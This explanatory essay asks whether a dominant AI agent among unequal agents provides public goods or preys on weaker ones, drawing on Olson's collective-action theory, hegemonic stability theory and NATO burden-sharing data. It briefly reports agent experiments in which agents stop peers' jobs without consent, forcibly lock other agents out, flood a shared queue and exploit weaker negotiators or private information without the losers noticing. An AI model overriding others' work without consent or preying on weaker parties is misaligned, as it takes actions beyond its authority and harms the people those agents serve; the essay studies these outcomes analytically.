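# Unequal AI agents: does a dominant agent provide public goods or prey on the weak?

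## What it means for one agent to dominate a group

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal on somebody's behalf by doing things like booking appointments, buying and selling, writing code and sending messages. More and more of these agents meet agents that work for someone else, and they are often unequal. One may plan further ahead, argue better or work faster than all the rest. The group can benefit if the strongest agent does work that helps everybody and that nobody else would do. The group can also do badly, or do well while its weaker members gain little. Scholars of international politics have long debated the same possibilities among states, mainly in arguments about hegemonic stability theory, which claims that an international order is open and stable when one state dominates it.

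Four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, share one account with an AI provider. Tonight the account can use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that providers use to meter their models), but the jobs the four want to run would need 288 million. Each researcher has an agent that can start jobs, stop them and write to the other agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents this case as a test in which all four agents run on the same model. Suppose instead that Nadia's agent runs on a far stronger model than the other three, and that the agents can also trade, for example by swapping a place in tonight's queue for a bigger one tomorrow. Nadia's agent could work out which jobs matter most to the four researchers together, draw up a schedule and monitor it until morning. With much the same skill, it could also stop Omar's jobs to make room for its own,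 or talk Rosa's agent into a swap that Rosa would never have accepted.

A capable agent could provide a lot here. Over 25 versions of the test, with four to sixteen researchers, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, and teams of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 12%. A single agent serving all the users at once achieved 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. The teams did worse partly because few agents took charge. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything during the night fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

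### Shared goods and free-riding

The token budget is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone may draw on and that each withdrawal reduces. The textbook example is a lake full of fish, and researchers have also had language models fish in simulated lakes. In one run in *Social Priors* (2026), an agent caught 30 tons in the first month while four others caught 10 each.

A public good differs in that one agent's use leaves no less for the others, and nobody can shut anyone out of it. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in a game where apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. The clean river is the public good because it makes apples grow for every agent, whoever cleaned it. An agent free-rides when it benefits from a public good without contributing to it, in this case by picking apples and leaving the cleaning to the others.

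Both kinds of good tend to produce social dilemmas, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes as situations where selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. Its everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) produced a more extreme example. Agents shared a job queue of limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating, so they sent it up to 30 requests a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

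Guo and colleagues give the exact conditions for a game to be a social dilemma. C(l) and D(l) are the average returns of a cooperating and a defecting agent when l of the N agents cooperate. The return when everyone cooperates must be higher than when everyone defects, C(N) > D(0), and higher than the return of a cooperator whom everyone else exploits, C(N) > C(0). Defecting must also bring an agent a higher return than cooperating, D(l) > C(l), when few agents cooperate, when many do, or both. The motive for defecting is fear in the first case and greed in the second.

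C and D are averages, so the definition treats agents as interchangeable. That assumption fails when one agent is dominant. In Nadia's group, three agents may be tempted to defect while the fourth is not, because it does the shared work so easily, or gains so much from it, that it would do the work whatever the others did. Or the fourth may be so good at grabbing tokens that it gains far more from defecting than the others ever could.

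Social dilemmas do not always end badly, at least among people. In her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments overuse a common-pool resource, and that letting them talk reduces the overuse. Game theory predicts that non-binding talk will change nothing, yet Ostrom found that it raised joint earnings.

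### Four ways to be the stronger party

"Stronger" can refer to capability, stake, positional power or information. People easily confuse the four because they tend to occur together in practice, but experiments can separate them.

Capability is what an agent can do, such as reason, plan, persuade and execute. Disposition is what it is inclined to do with that ability. We can't tell from an agent's capability alone whether it will provide public goods or prey on weaker agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market where everyone had the same budget and rules, only capability differed, and people represented by the stronger model got better prices without the losers noticing. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) lists disposition separately from core intelligence, speed, reliability and tool use, and points out that a gap can close on one of these and stay wide on another.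 Anthropic saw the difference between capability and disposition when it gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. Its most capable models often locked the other agents out by force before they made peace.

An agent's stake is its share of a common benefit. In the token-budget test, every agent on a team runs on the same model with the same tools, but the scoring gives some users' jobs more weight than others', so a well-run night is worth much more to one researcher than to another. The agent with the most to gain has the strongest reason to look after the budget, but it is no better at doing so than the other agents.

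An agent has positional power when the rules give it an advantage, such as moving first or last, or having no limit on what it may take. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested five language models as both buyers and sellers in negotiations. OpenAI's o3 captured 47.2% of the surplus (the total gain that a deal creates) as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. The study attributes the seller's advantage to moving first. The role mattered more than the model. Even the weakest seller, DeepSeek-V3-0324, captured 49.6%, more than the best buyer. Newer models may bargain better than these, which date from 2025, but the comparison between roles holds the model constant.

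Some positional advantages work automatically, as moving first seems to, but an agent has to notice and use others. *LLM Rationalis* (2025) gave negotiators a good or a bad alternative to a deal, and more or less time pressure. The language models mostly ignored this leverage, which a person would probably have used better. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extreme prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak.

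Information is the last of the four. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier agent and a purchaser agent had ten rounds to agree on a price. The supplier always proposed first, and the researchers varied only what it privately knew. When the supplier knew the maximum the purchaser would pay, it used that figure to anchor the price. A moderate information advantage could instead prevent the two from reaching a deal.

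An agent dominates a group when its capability, stake or positional power far exceeds that of each other member. Private knowledge alone is a less secure basis for dominance, since one leaked message can end it. But a capable agent can uncover information for itself. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents that find a flaw in a counterpart and build a strategy around it. Reid and colleagues note that the stronger agent is better placed to do both.

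### Total gain and its division

To tell whether the group does better under a dominant agent, and who receives the gain, an experimenter needs a baseline. The natural one is the same group without the inequality, which can be created by running every agent on the same model. Provision means that the dominant agent spends its own resources or effort on something that raises the group's total and leaves the others at least as well off as they would be among equals. Predation means that it uses superior strength or skill to take from the others what they would keep among equals.

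Suppose four equal agents would earn 10 each, and one of them then becomes dominant. The table gives some possible results, with invented numbers. Its last column is the Jain index, a standard measure of evenness. The index is the square of total earnings, divided by the product of the number of agents and the sum of their squared earnings. For four agents, it ranges from 0.25, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

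| Result | Total | Dominant agent | Each of the other three | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: four equals | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Total rises, even division | 60 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Total rises, uneven division, others gain slightly | 60 | 27 | 11 | 0.82 |
| Total rises, uneven division, others lose | 60 | 36 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Total falls, even division | 20 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Total falls, uneven division | 30 | 18 | 4 | 0.60 |

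Neither measure is enough on its own. A total of 60 can leave each weaker agent with 15, 11 or 8, and an index of 1.00 can mean that all the agents are rich or that all are ruined. The second problem has also appeared in an experiment. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) plotted fairness against joint earnings for pairs of language models in a repeated game and found a V-shaped relationship. Pairs that always betrayed each other were very equal and poor, pairs that always cooperated were very equal and well off, and pairs in which one model exploited the other were unequal, with joint earnings in between.

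A rising total that is divided unevenly is awkward to judge because it covers two quite different situations. At 11 each, the weaker agents are better off than they would be among equals, though each gets less than a fifth of the total. Whether they have a complaint depends on what counts as a fair share. If the dominant agent did all the work of scheduling, some of its 27 is compensation for that work, and an equal split would be hard to defend. At 8 each, the weaker agents are worse off than they would be among equals, which is predation even though the group's total has never been higher.

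The choice of baseline matters even more in a sale. If a purchaser would pay up to 100 for something that costs the supplier 60, the sale creates a surplus of 40, and equals might settle on a price of 80. A stronger supplier who gets 95 leaves the purchaser 5 better off than with no deal but 15 worse off than among equals. The purchaser is right to sign, even though the supplier has used its strength to take 15. The total surplus is 40 at either price, so looking only at the total would miss this difference.

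In the token-budget experiments, agents sometimes overrode their peers in ways that may have benefited the group. Paliskara and colleagues counted how often agents stopped or shrank a peer's job without its agreement. GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times a night, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Nights with such takeovers usually produced more value than nights without them in the same scenario. This is a correlation, and the label "without consent" comes from a language model whose judgments nobody checked against human ones. But a causal link is plausible. When demand is nearly three times the budget, some jobs have to be dropped, and an agent that stops the less valuable ones raises the total. The researchers whose jobs are stopped still bear the loss without having been consulted.

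An unequal result doesn't always mean that one party preyed on another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents and people chose between two roads after a warning that others might follow the same routing tip. The agents all reasoned alike and crowded onto one road. Groups of fifteen agents and five people did better overall than groups made up only of agents, but the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The people had shorter trips because they used the road the agents were avoiding, not because they forced or tricked the agents. Calling a result predatory requires evidence of how the gap arose as well as its size.

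### Unequal agents already in use

People already use agents of different quality. According to Anthropic's subscription table, the free plan includes the Sonnet and Haiku models but not the more capable Opus or Fable. The cheapest paid plan adds Opus and offers Fable only through usage credits, while the more expensive plans include Fable for up to half of the weekly allowance. Money can also buy more agents. Sharp and colleagues treat the number of agents a user can run as a separate source of advantage, closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool. Several weaker agents may even outperform a single stronger one, although the benefit shrinks when the agents are all alike.

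Hammond and colleagues include this inequality in their survey of the risks that arise when many advanced agents interact. More powerful agents, or a larger number of them, might persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones in ways that would be hard to capture in regulation, which could lead to a world in which "might makes right". In 2025, Hammond and colleagues judged that AI capabilities were not much more unequally distributed than other internet services. They expected the gap to matter more as models became better at using extra computation at run time to improve their results, because richer users could then buy better performance on each task.

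Hammond and colleagues call failed cooperation among agents with different goals "conflict", which they define as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could still gain without anyone else losing. This definition covers wasted gains but not a bad division of them. If Nadia's group can produce at most 60, then giving her agent 36 and each of the others 8 is on the frontier, and so is giving her agent all 60. They discuss unequal agents separately, under ethics, where they call for agents that can withstand the strategic efforts of more powerful ones.

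*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on whether the agents of well-resourced users monopolise scarce things such as appointment slots, and whether some rules lead dominant agents to exploit weaker ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites "some early evidence" that when agents of unequal power and capability negotiate, the less well-equipped one predictably loses.

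## Why a dominant agent may pay for everyone

The stronger party can also end up doing more than its share. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that when a group wants a public good, the member who wants it most tends to provide it, while the others contribute little or nothing. Olson assumed that members act independently and in their own interest, so his argument would apply even to an agent that cared only about Nadia's jobs. Drawing up a schedule for all four researchers would be worth the effort if her jobs gained enough from an orderly night.

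### How much one agent will buy

Suppose a public good comes in units, and q units are worth V(q) to the whole group and cost C(q). An agent with stake s enjoys sV(q), its share of the total value. If it pays for everything itself, it gains sV(q) − C(q). It should keep buying as long as its share of the next unit's value exceeds the unit's cost, and stop when the two are equal:

s × V′(q) = C′(q)

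Here V′(q) is what one more unit is worth to the group, and C′(q) is what that unit costs. The group does best at the quantity where V′(q) = C′(q), without the s. An agent that pays alone ignores what the next unit would be worth to everyone else, so it provides too little unless it holds the entire stake.

In a simple example, q units of a public good are worth 20√q to the group and cost 1 each. One more unit is worth about 10/√q to the group, so an agent with stake s, meaning it receives a share s of the value, stops buying when 10s/√q = 1. On its own, it buys 100s² units. If one agent has a stake of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, the large agent buys 49 units, which are worth 140 to the group. It receives 98 of that and pays 49, for a net gain of 49. A small agent on its own would buy one unit, but with 49 units already there, another would bring it about 0.14 and cost it 1. Each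 small agent therefore buys nothing and receives 14 for free, and the group's net gain is 91.

If the four agents have equal stakes of 0.25, they buy only 6.25 units between them. The group gains 43.75, or about 10.9 each if they split the cost evenly. The three small agents do better alongside a large one, gaining 14 each, even though their stakes are less than half as big. A group could gain at most 100, by buying 100 units. The unequal group comes close to that gain, while the equal group gets less than half of it.

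In this example, the group gets a fraction 1 − (1 − s)² of its best possible gain, where s is the largest stake. Four agents with equal stakes get 44% of that gain, ten get 19% and a hundred get 2%. Olson concluded more generally that larger groups fall further short of their common interest. But inequality can cancel the effect of size. If one agent has a stake of 0.7, the group gets 91% of the possible gain whether three or three hundred others share the remaining 0.3.

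An agent also has to decide whether to buy any of the good at all. Olson noted that the first unit of a public good is often disproportionately expensive, for instance because somebody has to set up an organisation first. With a setup cost of 10 in the example, the large agent still gains 39 by paying for everything. One of four equal agents paying alone would gain 6.25 before the setup cost and so lose 3.75 after it. Olson called a group privileged when at least one member would gain from the good even if it had to bear the full cost, so only the unequal group is privileged here.

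The four equals could still gain up to 90 together, but only if they coordinate. Olson thought a group like this, small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, might or might not provide the public good. In a group so large that nobody notices a single contribution, he expected no public good without coercion or a reward reserved for contributors. Even a privileged group can fail if several members would each be willing to pay alone, because each may hold back in the hope that another will pay. A group with one dominant agent avoids this problem, since everyone can see who has to pay.

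### Skill without a larger stake

Olson's large member has more to gain from the good than the others do. Nadia's agent is more capable than the others, but its stake may be no bigger. To isolate the effect of skill, we can keep all four stakes at 0.25 and let one agent produce each unit at a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. It stops producing at 25 units, where 2.5/√q = 0.5. The others would produce at most 6.25 units on their own, so they contribute nothing. The good is worth 25 to each agent. The skilled agent pays 12.5 and nets 12.5, while each free-rider keeps the full 25.

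| Group | Units bought | Gain of the paying agent | Gain of each other agent | Group's gain | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals splitting the cost | 6.25 | 10.9 (all four pay) | – | 43.75 | 100 |
| Stakes of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 49 | 49 | 14 | 91 | 100 |
| Equal stakes, one agent at half the cost | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 87.5 | 200 |

Skill alone can thus turn an agent into a provider, and the provider can end up worse off than those it serves. It may even end up worse off than it would be without the skill. Suppose its cost per unit is 0.75 instead of 0.5. It then provides about 11 units, again enough to make the others stop contributing, and gains 8.3. As one of four equals splitting the cost, it would have gained 10.9. With such a modest advantage, the agent saves too little per unit to make up for covering the whole cost, so it would do better to hide its skill.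 In this example, greater skill leaves the agent better off only if its cost per unit falls below about 0.57.

The last column of the table also shows that skill and stake differ in how close they bring the group to its best possible gain. Halving one agent's cost doubles that gain from 100 to 200, but the group still gets only 44% of it. A larger stake leaves the best possible gain at 100 and brings the group much closer to it. The fraction stays at exactly 44% because of the square root in the formula. More generally, a more skilled agent can do more for the group but still ignores what the others would gain from the next unit.

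An agent with no stake provides nothing, however capable it is, because with s = 0 the left side of the stopping rule is zero and no positive cost is low enough. If the agent that can produce at half the cost has no stake, and the other three share the value equally, those three provide about 11 units at full cost and gain 56 in total, out of a possible 200. They would do better to pay the skilled agent to produce, since any price between 0.5 and 1 per unit would leave both sides better off.

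An AI agent's stake depends on whose benefit it counts. In the river game that Guo and colleagues tested, an agent that was very good at cleaning but picked no apples would have no selfish reason to clean. An agent instructed to look after Nadia's jobs has her stake in the token budget. If it were instructed to look after all four researchers equally, it would in effect have a stake of 1, and the stopping rule would lead it to the best quantity for the group. This may partly explain why a single agent serving everyone did so much better than teams in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, though the single agent also didn't have to coordinate with anyone.

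### The exploitation of the great by the small

Olson described the large member's position as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that some members pay a larger share of the cost than they receive of the benefit. An agent exploited in this sense can end up richer or poorer than the others. In the first example, the large agent receives 70% of the value and pays 100% of the cost, yet it is by far the best off, with 49 against 14. In the second, the skilled agent receives 25% of the value, pays all of the cost and is the poorest of the four.

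*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives two reasons why small members tend to have the advantage when a large one bargains with them over contributions. First, a large member that stops providing hurts itself most, so its threat to stop is hard to believe. In the example, it would lose 49 and each small agent at most 14. Second, the large member gains less from winning, because a small ally can add little to the common effort even when it gives in. An alliance treaty further weakens the large member's bargaining position, since it usually commits the members to defend one another without settling who will pay.

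Changing the rules works better than threats. Suppose the four agents agree to divide the cost of every unit in proportion to their stakes. An agent with a stake of 0.1 then gets a tenth of each unit's value for a tenth of its cost, so it wants 100 units, as every other agent does, and that number maximizes total gain. But each small agent's gain would fall from 14 under free-riding to 10, while the large agent's would rise from 49 to 70, so the small agents would be right to refuse. If the large agent also paid each of them a rebate of 5, they would gain 15 each and it would gain 55, leaving all four better off than under free-riding. Olson and Zeckhauser favoured this kind of cost-sharing over appeals to fairness, which they expected to be divisive and to have little effect, because small members that contribute little are acting in their own interest.

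### NATO as a test case

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO, the military alliance between North American and European countries. They treated its defence as a public good, on the grounds that forces that deter an attack on one member can usually deter an attack on another at little extra cost.

Their model has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the simplest version, Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would alone. This is more than Little Atlantis would buy alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. The fuller version allows for the fact that real small countries do have armies. Protection from an ally works like extra income, and a country may spend part of that income on more defence. Big Atlantis still bears a disproportionate share of the burden. Suppose it has twice the population and income of Little Atlantis and spends exactly twice as much on defence. Both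 enjoy the same total protection, but Big Atlantis values one more unit twice as highly, and the unit costs both countries the same. So Big Atlantis will want to spend more, or Little Atlantis less, and the two-to-one division can't last.

Larger members should then spend a larger share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States, with a national product of $569 billion, spent 9.0% of it on defence. Germany, with $89 billion, spent 5.5%, and Luxembourg, with about half a billion, spent 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between size and defence burden was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. This was statistically significant at the 5% level, and data for 1960 gave a higher correlation of 0.64. Differences in income per person did not explain the relationship.

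The correlation depends heavily on one or two of the fourteen countries. Dropping the United States from the 1964 table lowers it to 0.36, which is not statistically significant in so small a sample. Dropping Portugal instead raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest burden, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser cited its forces there as spending for a purely national purpose. Such private benefits weaken free-riding, which led Olson and Zeckhauser to the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may maintain larger forces than allies who get on well.

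NATO also had something close to a control condition. Members shared the cost of its common pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages, so each paid a fraction of every addition. The correlation between national income and the share of income spent on these facilities was −0.54, the reverse of the earlier pattern. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined income and paid 74% of their military budgets, but only 37% of the cost of the shared facilities. This is stronger evidence than the first correlation, because the same countries behaved differently under a different rule. But the smaller members also had private reasons to pay, since the facilities all stood in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the property of the host countries.

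The evidence outside NATO was weaker. Larger countries were somewhat more likely to pay their full quotas to the United Nations. For foreign aid, a donor's size correlated strongly with its generosity in one data set, but in another the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

### Later doubts

A large country may spend heavily on defence for reasons unrelated to its allies. The American defence budget of 1964, for example, also paid for forces in Asia. *Free-riding in alliances* argues that larger countries have broader military interests, so their higher spending doesn't show that the smaller ones are free-riding. Its alternative is to look at growth in spending over time and test how small members respond when the largest one changes its budget. This is closer to Olson's logic, in which an agent cuts its own contribution because another has made one.

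Another way to separate the explanations would be to check whether large countries without allies also carry heavier defence burdens than small ones. If they do, the alliance isn't the cause. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88*, noted that researchers had rarely made this comparison, even though most studies of NATO and its Soviet-led rival, the Warsaw Pact, had found a correlation between size and burden. Earlier tests had also left little reliable evidence that small alliance members free-ride, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*, a summary of a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007.

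A low defence budget can also be part of a bargain. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, argues that European countries did not free-ride as a first resort during the Cold War, and that if they appear to be doing so today, it is because they agreed with the United States not to acquire nuclear weapons. On this view, forgoing nuclear weapons was a contribution that defence budgets don't measure. Defence budgets may also leave out peacekeeping, development aid and global health spending, which *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* counts as contributions.

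Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what each participant has at stake. In *Brothers in Arms* (2010), people placed in alliances against an outside enemy free-rode far less than the standard theory predicts, even when they couldn't communicate and wouldn't meet again. The solidarity could fade quickly once the enemy was gone. People evidently care about more than their own share, at least in a fight. Neither this result nor Olson's calculation shows whether the same is true of language models.

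These doubts leave Olson's logic standing, but the evidence that it explains NATO's spending is much weaker than the original correlation made it seem.

Olson's calculation also covers only a single decision, but allies and many AI agents deal with each other repeatedly. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a public good that states provide over many rounds. In each round the largest state names a coalition and the effort it expects from the members, who then decide how much to contribute. Excluding outsiders from the benefits is possible but takes resources. A very large leader gathers a few states that contribute a lot. As the leader's strength declines, more states generally take part, but each contributes less. A weaker leader can therefore bring in contributors that a stronger one would have left out or provided for without their help. This contrasts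 with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's earlier argument, based on Olson's reasoning, that a stable world economy needs one dominant provider.

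## Hegemonic stability theory, premise by premise

Kindleberger wrote *The World in Depression* (1973) to explain the Great Depression. He treated a stable world economy as a public good on which small and medium-sized countries would free-ride, and concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". According to Webb and Krasner's *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989), the stabilizer must keep its market open in a recession, supply the currency in which others trade, lend in a crisis, and invest in poorer regions.

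The political scientist Stephen Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, assumed that states want income, growth, social stability and political power, and asked how open trade affects each. A large, advanced state mostly benefits. Openness raises its income, and also its growth for as long as it keeps its technological lead. Changes in world prices cause little upheaval at home because foreign trade is only a small part of its economy. It also gains power, because closing its borders again would hurt its partners more than itself, which makes the threat to close them useful.

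Small states gain even more income from trade relative to their size, and Krasner thought they would have little political power whatever they did. He found medium-sized states hard to predict. The hegemon can "entice or compel" them, for example by offering access to its large market or by undercutting their exports elsewhere. Krasner rated open trade as most likely under a rising hegemon but also fairly likely among many small, advanced states, so in his version a hegemon helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary.

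Robert Gilpin offered a darker version in 1981. He argued, in Stone and colleagues' summary, that dominant powers build international institutions that reflect their own interests. Such an order could last a long time without benefiting the states under it.

### Paying, or making others pay

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal separated hegemonic stability theory into two different theories, one "benevolent" and one "coercive". A benevolent hegemon pays for the public good and tolerates free-riders, while a coercive one makes the others pay.

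Suppose a public good costs 50 and is worth 60 to the hegemon and 20 to each of two small states. The hegemon would gain 10 even if it paid the full cost, so the three states are a privileged group. But a hegemon with enough power has options other than paying for everything itself.

| Arrangement | Hegemon's gain | Each small state's gain | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hegemon pays 50 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
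| Everyone pays in proportion to their stake | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| The small states pay 25 each | 60 | −5 | 50 |

The group gains 50 in every row. In the second row, the hegemon uses force only to end free-riding, and the small states are still better off than they would be without the good. In the third row, the hegemon enriches itself by taking from them.

Coercion can even increase the group's total gain if the amount of the good can vary. In the earlier example, q units of the good are worth 20√q to the group and cost 1 each. A hegemon with a stake of 0.6 buys 36 units on its own, and the group gains 84. If it can force everyone to pay in proportion to their stake, it will want 100 units, and the group gains 100. The hegemon's gain rises from 36 to 60, but each small state's falls from 24 to 20, so the small states would prefer the benevolent hegemon even though the group as a whole gains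 more under the coercive one.

Snidal pointed out that both strands depend on two premises: that the goods are public, and that the other states can't act together to provide them. The usual conclusion, that a hegemon is good for the world, also requires that the hegemon wants an open economy and that everyone gains from it. Critics have attacked all four premises.

### Can a country be kept out?

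The political scientist John Conybeare argued in 1984 that free trade isn't a public good. A country can keep particular others out of its market by setting different tariffs and quotas for different trading partners. One country's access can also make another's less valuable. Stone and colleagues give the example of Mexico, whose exporters would lose their privileged position in the United States and Canada if a free-trade area covered all of the Americas.

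Hausken and Plümper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, agree that open trade isn't a pure public good, but reply that excluding countries takes a lot of effort. Somebody has to watch for cheating and enforce the penalties. Enforcement is itself a public good, since every member benefits when one of them takes the trouble to punish a cheat. Negotiating separately with each partner is also a lot of work. Four countries need six treaties to cover every pair, and 150 need 11,175.

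Governments therefore often choose to treat trade as a public good. Under a most-favoured-nation rule, a country that lowers a tariff for one member lowers it for all of them. One institution can also provide both kinds of benefit. Keohane notes in *After Hegemony* (1984) that only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, but that outsiders benefit too if its loans prevent a debt collapse.

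This premise fits Kindleberger's argument better than Krasner's. Hausken and Plümper name monetary affairs as the one area where states cannot exclude individual countries, and much of what Kindleberger wanted from a stabiliser was monetary. Krasner was writing about trade, where states can exclude others, though with drawbacks.

The ability to exclude free-riders also shifts bargaining power from them to the provider, which can then set the terms of access. Nadia's agent would not have this power if it only published a schedule for everyone to read, but it would if it also controlled who could start a job.

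### Cooperation without a hegemon

Suppose the hegemon in the first example splits into two equal states. The good still costs 50, but the stakes are now 30, 30, 20 and 20. The group is no longer privileged, since even a large state would lose 20 by paying alone. But the two large states can still provide the good by paying 25 each. Each then gains 5, the small states still get their 20 for free, and the group gains 50 as before.

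The difficulty is that one large state and the two small ones could also pay for the good, since they value it at 70 between them, which is more than it costs. Each large state would therefore prefer that the other three provide it, because it would then gain 30 instead of 5. Hausken and Plümper make the general argument that a few leading states can replace a hegemon, but that several different groups of leaders would be stable and each state prefers a group that leaves it out. They add that a single provider has lower transaction costs. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers did take over the hegemon's role from the United States in the mid-1970s.

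Snidal's models showed that a hegemon's decline can even improve both the total and its distribution. This can't happen in the 50-for-100 example, where the total is fixed, but it can with the variable good. In the table, a hegemon with a stake of 0.6 again splits into two states with 0.3 each, while the two small states stay at 0.2.

| Situation | Units bought | Group's gain | Each small state's gain |
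|---|---|---|---|
| One hegemon pays alone | 36 | 84 | 24 |
| Hegemon splits, no agreement | 9 | 51 | 12 |
| Hegemon splits, the two large states share the cost | 36 | 84 | 24 |
| Hegemon splits, all four share the cost | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Under the hegemon, the small states would refuse to share the cost, since that would reduce their gain from 24 to 20. After the split, they may get only 12 if talks fail, which makes sharing the cost and getting 20 more attractive. So the loss of a reliable provider can persuade free-riders to contribute, but only if they believe that cooperation might collapse. If they expect the two large states to keep cooperating without them, they will hold out for 24. In this example, the hegemon's decline could leave the group with anything from 51 to 100.

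Snidal concluded that cooperation needn't disappear when the hegemon declines. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) thought his argument was flawed, but they built a different model that supported his conclusion.

Keohane's case depends on playing the prisoners' dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. In his numbers, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In repeated play, a defector gains 1 once and can then lose 1 in every later round, because its partner stops cooperating. Against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, cooperating is at least as good as defecting as long as each round matters at least half as much as the one before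 it.

Governments deal with each other constantly on trade, money and energy, and only a few of them matter for any one agreement. Keohane counted about 150 states in 1984, but only 24 in the OECD, the organisation of advanced industrial countries, and seven at the economic summits. Members of groups that small can watch each other and respond to what each one does. International institutions help by setting common rules, which make it easier for governments to tell when someone has broken them.

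Keohane accepted that hegemony often plays an important, even crucial, role in creating institutions. But he argued that maintaining an institution is easier than founding one, so cooperation can outlast the power that set it up. This is easier to defend than the broader claim that a hegemon is never needed.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, argued that the critics had overstated their case. In her view, the theory's assumptions capture real barriers to free trade, including that states often know different things and that each state's best move depends on what the others do. Repeated dealings help only if governments can tell who has cheated. She also cites the economist Lester Telser's point that a good reputation can invite cheating, because a partner who trusts you is easier to deceive. Gowa's objection is strong where cheating is hard to see, as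 with hidden subsidies, but weaker for tariffs that governments have to publish.

### When a tariff pays

Another of Conybeare's objections concerns the hegemon's motives. A very large trader can gain by restricting trade. Suppose a large country buys grain abroad. It values the first unit at about 100 and each further unit at 1 less, while foreign farmers want about 40 for the first unit and 1 more for each further unit. Under free trade they exchange 30 units at a price of 70, and each side gains 450.

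The country then imposes a tariff of 20 per unit. Imports fall to 20 units, its consumers pay 80, and the farmers receive only 60. Consumers gain 200 and the government collects 400, so the importing country gains 600. The farmers' gain drops to 200. The total falls from 900 to 800, but the large country is 150 better off. A country too small to affect the world price couldn't gain this way. Foreign sellers would still get 70 elsewhere, so its own consumers would bear the whole tariff.

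The hegemon has the most market power, and so the most to gain from using it. In this example the result is predation in the full sense, because the farmers lose and the total shrinks. The threat of retaliation may not prevent this. Gowa acknowledges that if market power is unequal, the stronger country can end up better off than under free trade, even after the others retaliate with their own tariffs.

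She replied that a hegemon with a long future has reasons to hold back. She drew on the economics of limit pricing, where an established firm charges less than it could to keep rivals out of its market. Suppose the tariff brings the large country an extra 150 a year for two years. The farmers then find other customers, and the country gains 100 a year less than it would have under free trade. From the sixth year on, it has lost more than it gained. This restraint depends on whether the farmers can sell to anyone else and on how much the country cares about the distant future. A hegemon in decline may care less.

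Britain, the usual example of a hegemon that chose free trade, may have sacrificed little by doing so. Gowa cites Donald McCloskey's estimate that forgoing the most profitable tariff cost Britain no more than 4% of national income, and Douglas Irwin's estimate that cutting tariffs unilaterally cost it about 0.5% in the very short run. Irwin also found that Britain gained overall once he included the tariff cuts that its example encouraged abroad, so if he is right, its free trade required no generosity.

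Even the critics accept that a hegemon may also want openness for political reasons. In Krasner's account, a large state gains leverage over its partners as they come to depend on its market. But a state that opens its market to gain leverage may well use that leverage later, so this defence of the premise gives the partners little reassurance.

### Who gains from the order

In Kindleberger's version, everyone gains almost by definition, since the other states get stability while contributing little or nothing. The coercive version doesn't guarantee this. In the third row of the first table, the small states each give up 25 for something worth 20 to them.

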